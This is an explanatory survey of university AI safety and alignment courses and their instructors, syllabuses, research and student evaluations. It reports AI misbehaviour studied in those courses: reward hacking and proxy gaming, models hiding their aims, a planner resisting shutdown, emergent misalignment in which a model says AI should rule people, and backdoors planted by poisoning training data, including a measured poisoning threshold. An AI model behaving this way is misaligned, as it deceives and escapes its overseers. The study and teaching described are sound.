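# Who teaches AI safety and alignment courses at universities

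## What does an AI safety course teach, and what did Dan Hendrycks's contain?

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm, through failure, misuse or loss of control, and how to prevent it. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A general AI course may spend a week on these subjects. Since 2022, courses dedicated to them have moved from openly published lectures into university catalogues, and some carry credit toward a degree. One of the earliest was Introduction to ML (machine learning) Safety, created by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

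### Topics that recur in syllabuses

Robustness is a system's ability to behave well on unusual or hostile inputs. A driverless car that recognises a stop sign in sunshine but misses it in a blizzard lacks robustness. So does a chatbot that is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

That safety training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs and mark the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model until the second model scores its outputs highly. The method rewards whatever people approve of, so it works best where people can tell good work from bad. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that still work when people can't tell, for instance when an AI system has written more code than anyone has time to read.

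Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It matters for safety because a model's outputs may look fine during testing and change later. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Courses teach it largely through scenarios, such as a model that hides its aims until it is too late for its developers to intervene.

### Introduction to ML Safety

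Hendrycks and his colleagues announced the course in August 2022, after he had spent eight months on it. They had tested it that summer on students in the ML Safety Scholars programme. They wanted to reach machine learning researchers interested in safety, and undergraduates who hoped to start their own research. Applicants needed some mathematics and a grounding in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, the listing for a later run, required familiarity with deep learning, multivariate differential calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics.

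The course's makers thought an existing course, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals, was a good conceptual overview. But they knew of none on empirical safety research, in which people run experiments on actual models, and none with the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would expect. They also worried that most of the available material assumed readers unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects), which many machine learning researchers were not. Hendrycks therefore left the fuller discussion of existential risk until the end, and the closing assignment encouraged students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

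Hendrycks's course was run by the Center for AI Safety, and anyone could work through the materials online. There is no sign that it ever carried credit at Berkeley, though Hendrycks took his doctorate there, which may explain why the course is associated with the university. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* describes a virtual course with possible in-person sections at some universities and does not mention credit. The course's makers invited universities to run it themselves, so a host could have attached credit to its own section.

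### Risk as a product

Hendrycks borrowed the course's framework from safety engineering, the discipline that deals with accidents in aircraft, factories and the like. He broke risk into factors. A participant's review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, gives the formula, which in slightly different order is:

risk = hazard (its probability and severity) × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a possible source of harm. One of the course's examples was a slippery floor. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them.

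A hypothetical example shows how the factors combine. Suppose a corridor is wet on 20 days a year, 50 people cross it on each wet day, one crossing in 500 ends in a fall, and each fall puts the victim off work for a week. The expected loss is 20 × 50 × 1/500 = 2 falls, or two weeks of work, a year. If the cleaners mop sooner and the corridor is wet on only 10 days, the loss halves. A sign that sends half the walkers another way also halves it, as do shoes that make a fall half as likely. Together, the three measures cut the loss to a quarter of a week, which removes seven-eighths of the risk even though none of them is very good alone.

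The technical parts of the course correspond roughly to those measures.

**Robustness** reduces vulnerability. The lectures covered adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make a model fail, and "black swans", events so rare and extreme that the training data contain nothing like them. Much of the practical advice was to train models on altered or difficult data. Hendrycks also covered certified robustness, which offers a mathematical guarantee of how a network will behave on new inputs.

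**Monitoring** reduces exposure to hazards, and it had the most lectures of the four parts. Anomaly detectors flag inputs unlike those in the training data so that an operator can take over. Calibration means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The lecture on transparency covered what most syllabuses now call interpretability, with a warning that many such tools produce attractive pictures but little understanding. Another lecture covered Trojans, hidden functions that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data and that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them. The last lecture covered behaviour that nobody programmed, including proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on an imperfect measure of a goal without achieving the goal. In a well-known example from the review,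 an AI system ran up points in a boat-racing game by exploiting a bug instead of playing the game well.

**Alignment** reduces the hazard itself, which is a model with the wrong goals. One lecture covered the difference between honesty and truthfulness. A model is honest if its statements match its own internal representations, and truthful if its statements are correct, so an honest model can still be wrong. Another lecture, on machine ethics, covered whether models could learn enough about competing moral theories to restrain the behaviour of other AI systems. Hendrycks postponed a lecture on reducing power-seeking because there was very little experimental work to teach.

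**Systemic safety** concerns the setting in which people build and use AI. It covers better forecasting for institutions, defence against cyberattacks, and ways for AI systems to cooperate instead of fighting. It doesn't correspond to any single factor in the formula.

Hendrycks's course dates from a few months before ChatGPT made RLHF widely known. It had no lecture devoted to RLHF or scalable oversight, and it covered a good deal of work on image classifiers but less on training chatbots.

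### Eight weeks online

The spring 2023 run lasted from 20 February to 21 April. Students watched recorded lectures and completed readings, written homework and coding tasks. The eight-week syllabus began with a review of deep learning, followed by a week introducing safety engineering, including several models of how accidents happen. The third week covered robustness, and the fourth and fifth covered monitoring. The sixth week was on alignment, which the syllabus called "control", the seventh on systemic safety, and the last on existential risk.

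Students chose two of four coding assignments, which covered deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics. The organisers advised students with deep learning experience not to choose the deep learning assignment. Written assignments tested the lecture material, and a longer review took up the last weeks.

Hendrycks's readings accommodated an audience of mixed opinions. In the second week, students could read either an argument that the easiest route to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover or a technical paper on tricking systems that answer questions about a text. Students who had no patience with takeover scenarios could avoid them for most of the course. A later version of the syllabus made this harder towards the end by requiring two of Hendrycks's own papers from 2023: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and an argument that natural selection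 favours AIs over humans.

### What a participant made of it

The most detailed assessment of the course is *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, by an engineer in the oil and gas industry who took the course while on Refine, a programme for newcomers to alignment research. The engineer watched the videos and browsed the review questions but did not do the assignments. The engineer had no working experience of machine learning but did have experience of safety engineering, and the assessment is most useful on that subject. Thomas Woodside, who had helped to make the course, added replies to the text.

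The engineer liked the systematic approach and the idea of several imperfect barriers, but could not see how the course's parts fitted the formula. The engineer thought exposure should mean contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring reveals a hidden one. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could recognise a dangerous situation and stop the AI system from operating in it, which does reduce contact. The engineer's own example of an alarm on a wet floor supports Woodside's point, because the alarm prompts people to walk around the hazard. The complaint about robustness and alignment is harder to answer. The engineer asked how a model could be robust but not aligned if its goals carry over reliably from training to use. The answer would be that a model can reliably pursue a goal that was wrong from the beginning. The engineer saw that possibility, but thought the course should have distinguished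 the two concepts more clearly.

Another doubt was whether the techniques would scale, since rotating pictures to improve an image classifier seemed very different from aligning a far more powerful system. Woodside agreed, and said only that such work can give insight into what general robustness requires.

Woodside and the engineer disagreed more sharply over capabilities. Hendrycks taught that safety researchers should avoid making AI systems more powerful as a side effect, but the engineer suspected that a more robust classifier was just a better classifier. Woodside answered that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, though he conceded that anomaly detection is more closely connected to general capability. The engineer had a similar doubt about calibration, which makes a model's forecasts more useful to anyone, and Woodside did not respond to it.

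The engineer also found the material on existential risk thin, because it relied on famous people's opinions and general arguments and didn't explain concretely how present systems might lead to catastrophe. Woodside said that this part was unfinished. A reader of the review defended the light treatment, saying that some students want only the technical content and that a heavy emphasis on extinction might put them off. The engineer thought that in that case it would be better to drop the chapter than to keep a weak one. Hendrycks wanted to persuade sceptical researchers, and a list of famous people who are worried seems unlikely to do that.

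### The textbook

Hendrycks later wrote a textbook for a wider audience of students, practitioners and others. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) was published by Taylor & Francis and is free to read online. It treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning.

The book keeps some of the earlier material, including proxy gaming, adversarial attacks, safety engineering and black swans. It adds much that the 2022 course left out because Hendrycks had limited that course to areas with an experimental machine learning component. It discusses at length malicious use, competition between developers, and how organisations cause accidents. It also brings in economics through collective action problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. Other topics include safety standards, international treaties, and how widely available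 advanced AI should be.

An abridged and updated version is available free on Coursera. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the main risks, and governance. A course at the Fields Institute in Toronto lists the book.

### Hendrycks's views on risk, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The online profile *Dan Hendrycks* credits Hendrycks with coordinating it. *AI Safety Briefing* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. The statement was presumably easier to sign because it didn't commit them to any specific action.

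Hendrycks was more specific in March 2025, when he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The three argued that a state which tried to dominate others by building it first would invite sabotage by its rivals, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts, as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

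*The MisAnthropic Statement* also concerns a bid for dominance, this time by a company rather than a state. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories object that Anthropic repeatedly warns of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, while racing to get there first. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Hendrycks, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and several academics who work on AI safety, among them Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal.

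*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports more detailed charges from the Center. The Center accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped commitments to unilateral pauses from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models. Hendrycks said the signatories, who agree on little else, all see a danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance for the good of everyone.

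In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety described itself as joining a coalition. Six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The second description is more informative, and the statement's contact addresses are the Center's.

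Anthropic has defended its approach in general terms but does not seem to have answered the charges one by one. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remains true to its vision and wants "a race to the top on safety", in which AI developers compete to be careful. The two sides largely agree that the danger exists. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors in its own prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They disagree about whether a company that believes this should be building the technology at all.

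Hendrycks has industry ties of his own. Elon Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, named him as an adviser when it launched in July 2023, and he became an adviser to Scale AI in 2024. He took a salary of one dollar from each.

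## Who teaches AI safety at Stanford, Toronto and elsewhere in North America?

Hendrycks's course was open to anyone but apparently carried no credit. From 2023, universities in the United States and Canada began offering their own courses for credit. Many of these started with one academic who already worked on the subject, and their content varies a good deal with that academic's field.

### CS120 at Stanford

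Max Lamparth created Introduction to AI Safety while he was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. He trained as a physicist and finished his doctorate in Munich in August 2023. According to his Stanford University profile, *Max Lamparth*, the course first ran in spring 2024. It had two codes, CS120 in computer science and STS 10 in science, technology and society. In *Fellowship Spotlight*, an interview with CISAC, the Stanford security centre where he was a fellow, Lamparth said that the double listing had attracted students with diverse opinions and that he could not have run the course without his three advisers, Clark Barrett, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards. Students earned three units for STS 10, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* described a basic knowledge of machine learning as helpful but not required.

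Lamparth taught the course again in fall 2024 and fall 2025. The schedules from Stanford University (2024) and Stanford University (2025) both begin with a lecture on what safe AI means, an optional review of machine learning, and two lectures on turning human preferences into something a model can learn. They also include training data, present-day safety needs and scalable oversight.

The course had two lectures on interpretability in 2024, one for cases where researchers can see inside a model and one for cases where they can't, but only one in 2025. Lamparth also dropped a lecture on the problems with treating AI systems as if they were human. New subjects in 2025 included mental health, formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification) and social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. More guests came from industry,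 including Declan Grabb and Andrea Vallone of OpenAI on mental health and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on jailbreaks. In 2024 Lamparth was still lecturing on 5 December, but in 2025 lectures ended before Thanksgiving, which left the last two sessions for project work.

Students took a weekly quiz on the lectures and readings, and attendance was compulsory. A final project made up a third of the grade. It could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students who didn't program could still do well. Each student also wrote two peer reviews, which counted for a tenth of the grade in 2024 and a twelfth in 2025.

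It is less clear who taught the course in 2026, if anyone did. In February, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) listed it as an autumn course taught by Lamparth. But in late November 2026 the course website still showed the fall 2025 schedule, and no other source confirms that the course ran again. Lamparth is now a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. In spring 2026 he was listed as teaching a different course, AI as Technology Accelerator.

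### Lamparth's views on risk

Lamparth worries mainly about unreliable systems in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. He told CISAC that training can make a language model favour some kinds of behaviour but cannot guarantee them. He and his colleagues had compared national security experts with language models in a wargame. The two groups' decisions overlapped considerably, but the models' choices depended on which model was used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. In a related study, models playing national leaders tended to start arms races, and some used nuclear weapons first. Lamparth concluded that there was no responsible way to automate military decisions with language models "in the foreseeable future".

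He was nearly as doubtful about mental health care. His team tested ten models with 16 questionnaires reflecting conditions such as psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and found that most could harm a user in an emergency. These results are from about 2024 and newer models may well do better, but his point about guarantees doesn't depend on any one model's score.

In a later interview with the Hoover Institution, Lamparth said the two main risks are that organisations will use AI too early because they fear others will do so first, and that a few companies will control the technology and use it to replace workers. He called the second risk "the more immediate danger". As an example of that control, he said Anthropic had just restricted the use of its best models for academic AI research, and had at first made them less capable at such work without telling users. He wants independent audits,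 and liability for developers whose models cause harm. He opposes rules that only one or two large developers could realistically follow.

Lamparth also thinks the same research can address both present harms and long-term dangers, according to *Your AI safety focus is downstream of your AGI timeline*, an essay by someone working through CS120 independently. The essayist was not yet convinced. The first week's reading treated AI safety as a political and social problem, with examples such as driverless cars and police software. The essayist thought public consultation would suit slow progress in AI, but fast progress would make it more urgent to prevent catastrophes from the start. Lamparth's position is persuasive for reliability, since a method that made models predictable would help in both medical and military uses, but less so for the concentration of power, which a more reliable model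 might even increase.

### Other Stanford courses

Lamparth also taught Introduction to AI Governance (STS 14, or CS 134) in winter 2025. Stanford's course website lists the other instructors as computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, historian of information systems Paul Edwards, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student who was a vice chair for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The classes covered copyright, the quality of AI evaluations, openly released models, and regulation in the US, the EU and China. One class was a case study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the last included arguments for and against the idea that AI poses an existential risk. Students could write a two-page paper for each of eight lectures or one long paper at the end. If they did both, the better grade counted.

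Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* has a much narrower scope. It is a technical course on making an AI far more intelligent than people act as its operator intends. It excludes misuse by ill-intentioned people, bias, governance, the moral status of AI, and the problem of combining people's conflicting preferences. Students write an opinion, review or research paper, and are recommended to have taken a graduate course in machine learning and a course on agents. The course description echoes the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, so the course is presumably no older than that, but its exact term and instructor are unclear.

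The readings include *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper on why an AI system that is unsure what its operator wants might allow a shutdown. Suppose an AI system assigns equal probability to an action being worth +10 or −8 to its operator. If it acts at once, the expected value is (10 − 8)/2 = 1. If it waits, and the operator permits the good action but blocks the bad one, the expected value is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. So the system does better if it doesn't disable the off switch. The advantage disappears if the system is already certain, and it shrinks if the operator often judges badly.

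Stanford also has courses that approach safety through engineering. Madeleine Udell's Constrained and Safe AI (*MS&E 318*), scheduled for January to March 2026, requires a background in optimisation and covers applications in robotics, finance and health care as well as language models (Udell, 2026).

### Roger Grosse's course at Toronto

Roger Grosse taught AI Alignment (CSC2547) at the University of Toronto in winter 2024. He believed it was the fifth time a major university had offered the subject as a regular course, and all but one of the others were less than six months old. Much of the field's thinking was scattered across the internet, so Grosse warned his students that the course's organisation would be experimental. He lectured on topics that lacked a convenient literature, and students presented papers on better-documented ones, such as robustness.

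The first half of the course covered idealised models of powerful AI. An optimal planner compares every possible course of action and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Universal induction makes predictions using every computer program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs, though no real computer could carry it out in full.

Grosse began with these models because he wanted to study the risks of systems that didn't exist yet. Idealised agents differ from real ones in crucial ways, but researchers can often state precisely how they would behave, then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose a planner earns one point for every day it runs. It will stop people from switching it off if it can, because a shutdown would end the points. If the designers award it the same total whether or not it is shut down,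 it no longer has that reason to resist. The danger comes from how the reward treats a shutdown, which a developer can check in a real system.

The second half covered methods for language models: RLHF, interpretability, scalable oversight, and ways to keep a model harmless under attack. Grosse also planned to combine language models with social choice theory, so that a model could take account of people's different preferences.

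The course does not seem to have run again. It appears only once in Grosse's teaching list, the University of Toronto's *Past Courses*, where the latest entry is a general neural networks course in winter 2025.

Grosse is also a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science Team. He writes on his home page that he works there on training data attribution, or tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples that produced it. He thinks alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now".

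His fellowship project, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, is about safety cases, the arguments a developer would need to show that a powerful system is safe. One aim is to find out what a stage of training has changed in a model. Another is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or at least to put an upper limit on how often they occur. Ordinary testing can't set that limit low enough. If testers try 10,000 representative prompts and see no malign plan, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that would still allow up to 30,000 malign plans.

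### How an AI might go rogue

Grosse has also tried to explain how a language model could come to carry out a harmful plan that no human intended. The older arguments for catastrophic risk assumed agents that plan far ahead, and these seem to have little in common with current language models. The abstract of his talk "On the origin of rogue AI", in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, offers a hypothesis to close that gap. With some explanation added, it goes like this:

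1. During pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. This makes complex behaviours more compressible, meaning that it takes less information to specify them. A model that has read about thousands of negotiations might need only a short instruction to negotiate.
2. Compressible behaviours create a smoother "fitness landscape", which is the relation between small changes to a system and how well it performs. On a rough landscape, most small changes break whatever was working. On a smooth one, they often bring small improvements.
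3. An evolutionary search tries variations and keeps the ones that succeed, so it gets further on a smooth landscape. Training by trial and error could act as such a search, and so could developers who copy the agents that perform best.
4. The search could produce tendencies such as reward hacking (much the same as proxy gaming), consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) and punishment of others.
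5. If this is correct, larger language models will open up several routes to catastrophe that had previously existed only in philosophical thought experiments.

The hypothesis connects the two halves of Grosse's course, because it describes how a language model could gradually come to resemble the idealised planner. The evidence for the fourth step is uneven. Researchers have already observed reward hacking in language models, but a tendency to punish is more speculative. Developers might also notice the early signs and select against them, though that would favour systems whose bad behaviour is hard to notice.

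### Princeton, Utah and Massachusetts

Elad Hazan, who works on optimisation and control, taught AI Safety & Alignment (COS 597Q) at Princeton in fall 2023. He describes it in *Teaching* as an advanced seminar on AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory.

Peter Henderson taught a Princeton seminar of the same name, COS 598A, in spring 2025. Paper debates counted for 35% of the grade. According to Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), one student presented a paper, two defended it and two criticised it, as reviewers do with a conference submission. Critics who found the experiments unconvincing had to say which experiments were missing. The audience scored the paper before and after the debate, so the debaters could see whether they had changed anyone's mind. A group project, which began with a short grant proposal, counted for another 50%.

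Henderson's course covered more law than most technical courses do. His governance readings included an antitrust case, *United States v. RealPage*, along with articles on antitrust and on whether people harmed by AI could sue its developers. For a class on the wider setting in which people use AI, students could choose to debate the study Lamparth had worked on, which covered arms races and nuclear strikes.

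Daniel Brown's course at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, approached alignment through robotics. The course dates match fall 2023. Students began with robots that copy human demonstrations, then studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers what the person is trying to achieve. They then covered RLHF, another way to learn what people want. They completed three programming assignments on these methods and a research project. One class out of about 30 covered existential risk, with a reading on catastrophic AI risks.

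Scott Niekum's AI Alignment (CS 690S) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst has a similar emphasis on learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) lists the course for spring 2026, and Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists it for fall 2026. Galen Pogoncheff taught another course called AI Alignment, which UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment* (2026) lists for winter 2026.

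### Courses for mathematicians

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, has argued for teaching AI safety to mathematics students. "Many of today's math majors will be tomorrow's AI engineers," Levine (2023) wrote in *Math (education) for AI safety*, the abstract of a talk about how to get students to think through the ethics of their future work. He later produced lecture notes for a Cornell course, Mathematics for AI Safety, but it is unclear which term he taught it.

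Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching a course with the same title at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, from 14 September to 9 December 2026. It is also a University of Toronto graduate course, MAT1510. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) sets a limit of 60 students, who can attend in person or online. The course is free for students from sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others 500 Canadian dollars. It has no formal prerequisites. The grade depends on a final project, in which students should aim for a new contribution to research.

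Liokumovich recommends the notes from the courses taught by Grosse, Levine and Harvard's Boaz Barak, but almost reverses Grosse's order of topics. He starts with forecasts of AI capabilities, including what may happen when AI systems automate AI research. He then covers the theory of deep learning, the training of language models, jailbreaks and interpretability. He leaves idealised agents, which Grosse put at the beginning, until the tenth week. There was much more to teach about actual language models by 2026 than in early 2024, which may be part of the reason.

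### When raters disagree

Aaron Roth is teaching The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment (CIS 7000) at the University of Pennsylvania in fall 2026. Roth is a theorist who studies fairness, privacy and game theory, and he taught *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2026) there in the spring. His home page, *Aaron Roth*, lists recent papers on alignment through competition and on "preference-based alignment", the family of methods that includes RLHF. Someone with this background would naturally ask what happens in RLHF when the people who judge the outputs want different things.

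Suppose that three raters rank three answers:

- Rater 1: A > B > C
- Rater 2: B > C > A
- Rater 3: C > A > B

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

RLHF commonly summarises such judgements with the Bradley–Terry model, which Chen and Arora (2024), in *Lecture 9*, a Princeton lecture, compare to chess ratings. Each answer gets a single score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one answer beats the other:

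ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = r(A) − r(B)

A two-to-one result means odds of 2, so the scores would have to satisfy three equations:

r(A) − r(B) = ln 2

r(B) − r(C) = ln 2

r(C) − r(A) = ln 2

The right-hand sides add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The left-hand sides add up to zero because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so no set of scores can satisfy all three equations. The model fits best when A, B and C have the same score, but it then predicts an even split in every comparison, when the actual split is two to one. More votes from the same raters won't fix this mismatch.

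A social choice theorist would see the misfit as a disagreement among three people and ask what a fair compromise looks like, whereas an engineer might blame noisy data and collect more. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers the classic results, including Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Perfect cycles may be rare among real raters, but a single score can also serve people badly without one, for example when the same majority always outvotes the same minority.

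Other instructors have built whole courses around this problem. In Northwestern University's *COMP_SCI 496*, Professor Elkind has students apply social choice theory to RLHF, mostly by presenting papers published since 2023 and trying to extend them. Bernardo Zacka, a political scientist, and Bailey Flanigan, who works in both political science and computing, teach MIT's spring undergraduate course *C42 AI Alignment*. They compare bureaucracies' decision-making rules with those of AI systems, and ask how well technical methods for collecting people's preferences capture their considered views.

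## How does Boaz Barak's course at Harvard work, and what did its students say?

Boaz Barak is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who also works part-time at OpenAI. In fall 2025 he taught CS 2881R, a graduate course and Harvard's first on AI safety. While planning the course, he asked for ideas in *Call for suggestions*. He wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, from bias and surveillance to loss of control, and to see what the field could learn from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Barak and his staff published most of the course's lectures, the students' projects and Harvard's evaluation of it, so outsiders can learn more about this course than about most others.

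### Getting a place

Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in the interest form. MIT students could also apply. Every applicant had to complete Homework Zero, which Barak attached to his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), and the staff chose students based on their homework scores, interest and background. About 65 took the course.

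Homework Zero asked applicants to reproduce a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer programming requests with insecure code and not to mention the flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should rule over people. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

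Researchers often explain this by a general trait, or persona, inside the model. Training that rewards hidden flaws in code could teach the model a specific coding habit or make it more malicious in general, and the general change may be easier to learn. If so, a developer who trains a model on a small set of bad examples could change its behavior far more than intended.

The homework was a sensible entrance test because applicants had to train a model and measure its behaviour, which is most of what the course later required. The formal prerequisites in the syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), were more mathematical and included proofs, probability and information theory as well as machine learning and Python. One student wrote afterwards that the course didn't use "any real math".

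### Weekly experiments and a replication

The class met on Thursdays for nearly three hours. Students read papers in advance and discussed them online. Barak or a guest lectured, and in most weeks a group of students presented an experiment on the same topic. Three undergraduates, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, wrote up the first week and link to a student experiment on how emergent misalignment generalises. For that week, the syllabus had suggested testing the reverse effect by training a model on the outputs of a "good persona" to see whether its behaviour improved elsewhere. For the class on deception, it suggested giving models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives to see whether they lied.

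These presentations were voluntary and earned no credit. Rinberg thought they were a very good idea but needed more guidance from the staff. Rinberg also thought students should get extra credit for presenting or be able to present in place of the midterm assignment.

For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five suggested papers and added a small change, such as a different model, dataset or style of prompt. Rinberg wanted work that was hard to do but easy to check, and a grader can quickly compare a student's graph with the published one. Because of the added change, students couldn't simply run an AI coding tool on the paper's original code, though Rinberg expects that better tools may eventually make even the changed version too easy. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and set more ambitious assignments because of it.

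Rinberg also thinks universities can do useful work by replicating AI safety research. In his view, many papers in the field essentially report that the researchers tried something and it worked, and academics can find out when it stops working.

### A final project on poisoned data

Most students did the final project in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or attempt something more open-ended. For open-ended projects, the staff also expected a literature review and an explanation of how the work might make AI safer. Each group wrote a one-page proposal, met a teaching fellow, and produced a poster and a paper of five to ten pages. Barak reimbursed up to about $500 of costs per project, though most groups spent much less.

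One project was about backdoors, which Hendrycks's course called Trojans. The students wanted to know how much of a model's training data an attacker would have to poison for a backdoor to work. They trained 175 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 16 proportions of poisoned data, and estimated the proportion at which the backdoor activated half the time.

The abstract in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) puts the threshold for a backdoor at 3.60% poisoned training examples, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.33% to 3.82%. The backdoor appeared quite suddenly around that level rather than strengthening gradually as the proportion rose. Near the threshold, identical training data produced a backdoor in some runs and not in others. A developer who finds no backdoor in a model trained on suspect data therefore can't assume that a second model trained on the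 same data will be clean. The 3.60% figure is for one small model, and the threshold may be quite different for other models or other kinds of poisoning.

Another group did the sort of checking Rinberg had in mind. Anthropic had reported that its models could sometimes detect and name a concept researchers had inserted into their internal workings. The students got a much smaller model to do this 20% of the time, but the result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The model was better at judging how strongly they had inserted a concept, with up to 70% accuracy.

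### What the students thought

Forty-four of the 65 students evaluated the course, though some skipped questions (Harvard, 2025). Ratings run from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |

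Of the 35 students who rated the course overall, 23 called it excellent. The 30 who didn't answer that question may have been less enthusiastic, so the mean rating could be somewhat too high. Students particularly liked the guest speakers and the projects. They reported about five and a half hours of work a week outside class, and twice as many found the course easy or very easy as found it difficult.

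Feedback was the only item in the table that scored below the department's average. One student reported receiving "barely any", while another called it thorough. Many of the other complaints were about organisation. The staff used Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for assignments and a separate website for the syllabus, but not Canvas, Harvard's usual system. They announced the final project late, and one student complained that requirements changed with less than a week left. Rinberg agreed that the projects should start earlier and that students should see the grading criteria sooner. Several students also wanted more technical lectures or problem sets.

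Students mostly thought very highly of Barak himself. One student called him the best lecturer they had ever had, but another thought he had lost interest halfway through the term and left much of the work to one teaching fellow.

The most serious criticism was that the course took the AI industry's current work on safety "as gospel", although much of that work was speculative, and left too little time to challenge the guest speakers. Another complaint was that putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. These remarks occur several times in the evaluation in nearly the same words, so they probably came from one student. Of the 29 students who answered a question about expressing views on controversial topics, 27 said they felt comfortable doing so.

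The critic still had a point about the speakers, because students can feel free to disagree and still hear mostly one side. Four of the ten guests named on the 2025 syllabus worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. The other two were Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, outside groups that study deceptive AI.

Of the 32 students who answered, 18 said the course had influenced their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". Students' conclusions about AI varied. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another still expected AI to be a normal technology in the near future, with harms such as scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs.

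### The second run, in fall 2026

Barak is teaching the course again in fall 2026, and it still includes Homework Zero. The new syllabus has sessions on cyber capabilities, biosecurity and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that people should respect), and a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

The course still had 13 sessions, so the new subjects left less time for older ones. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic covered jailbreaks, other attacks on models, and computer security in a single class. In 2026, Carlini lectured on cyber capabilities, meaning the ability of AI systems to hack. Reward hacking was previously part of the class on scheming and deception, but in 2026 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed it together with grading.

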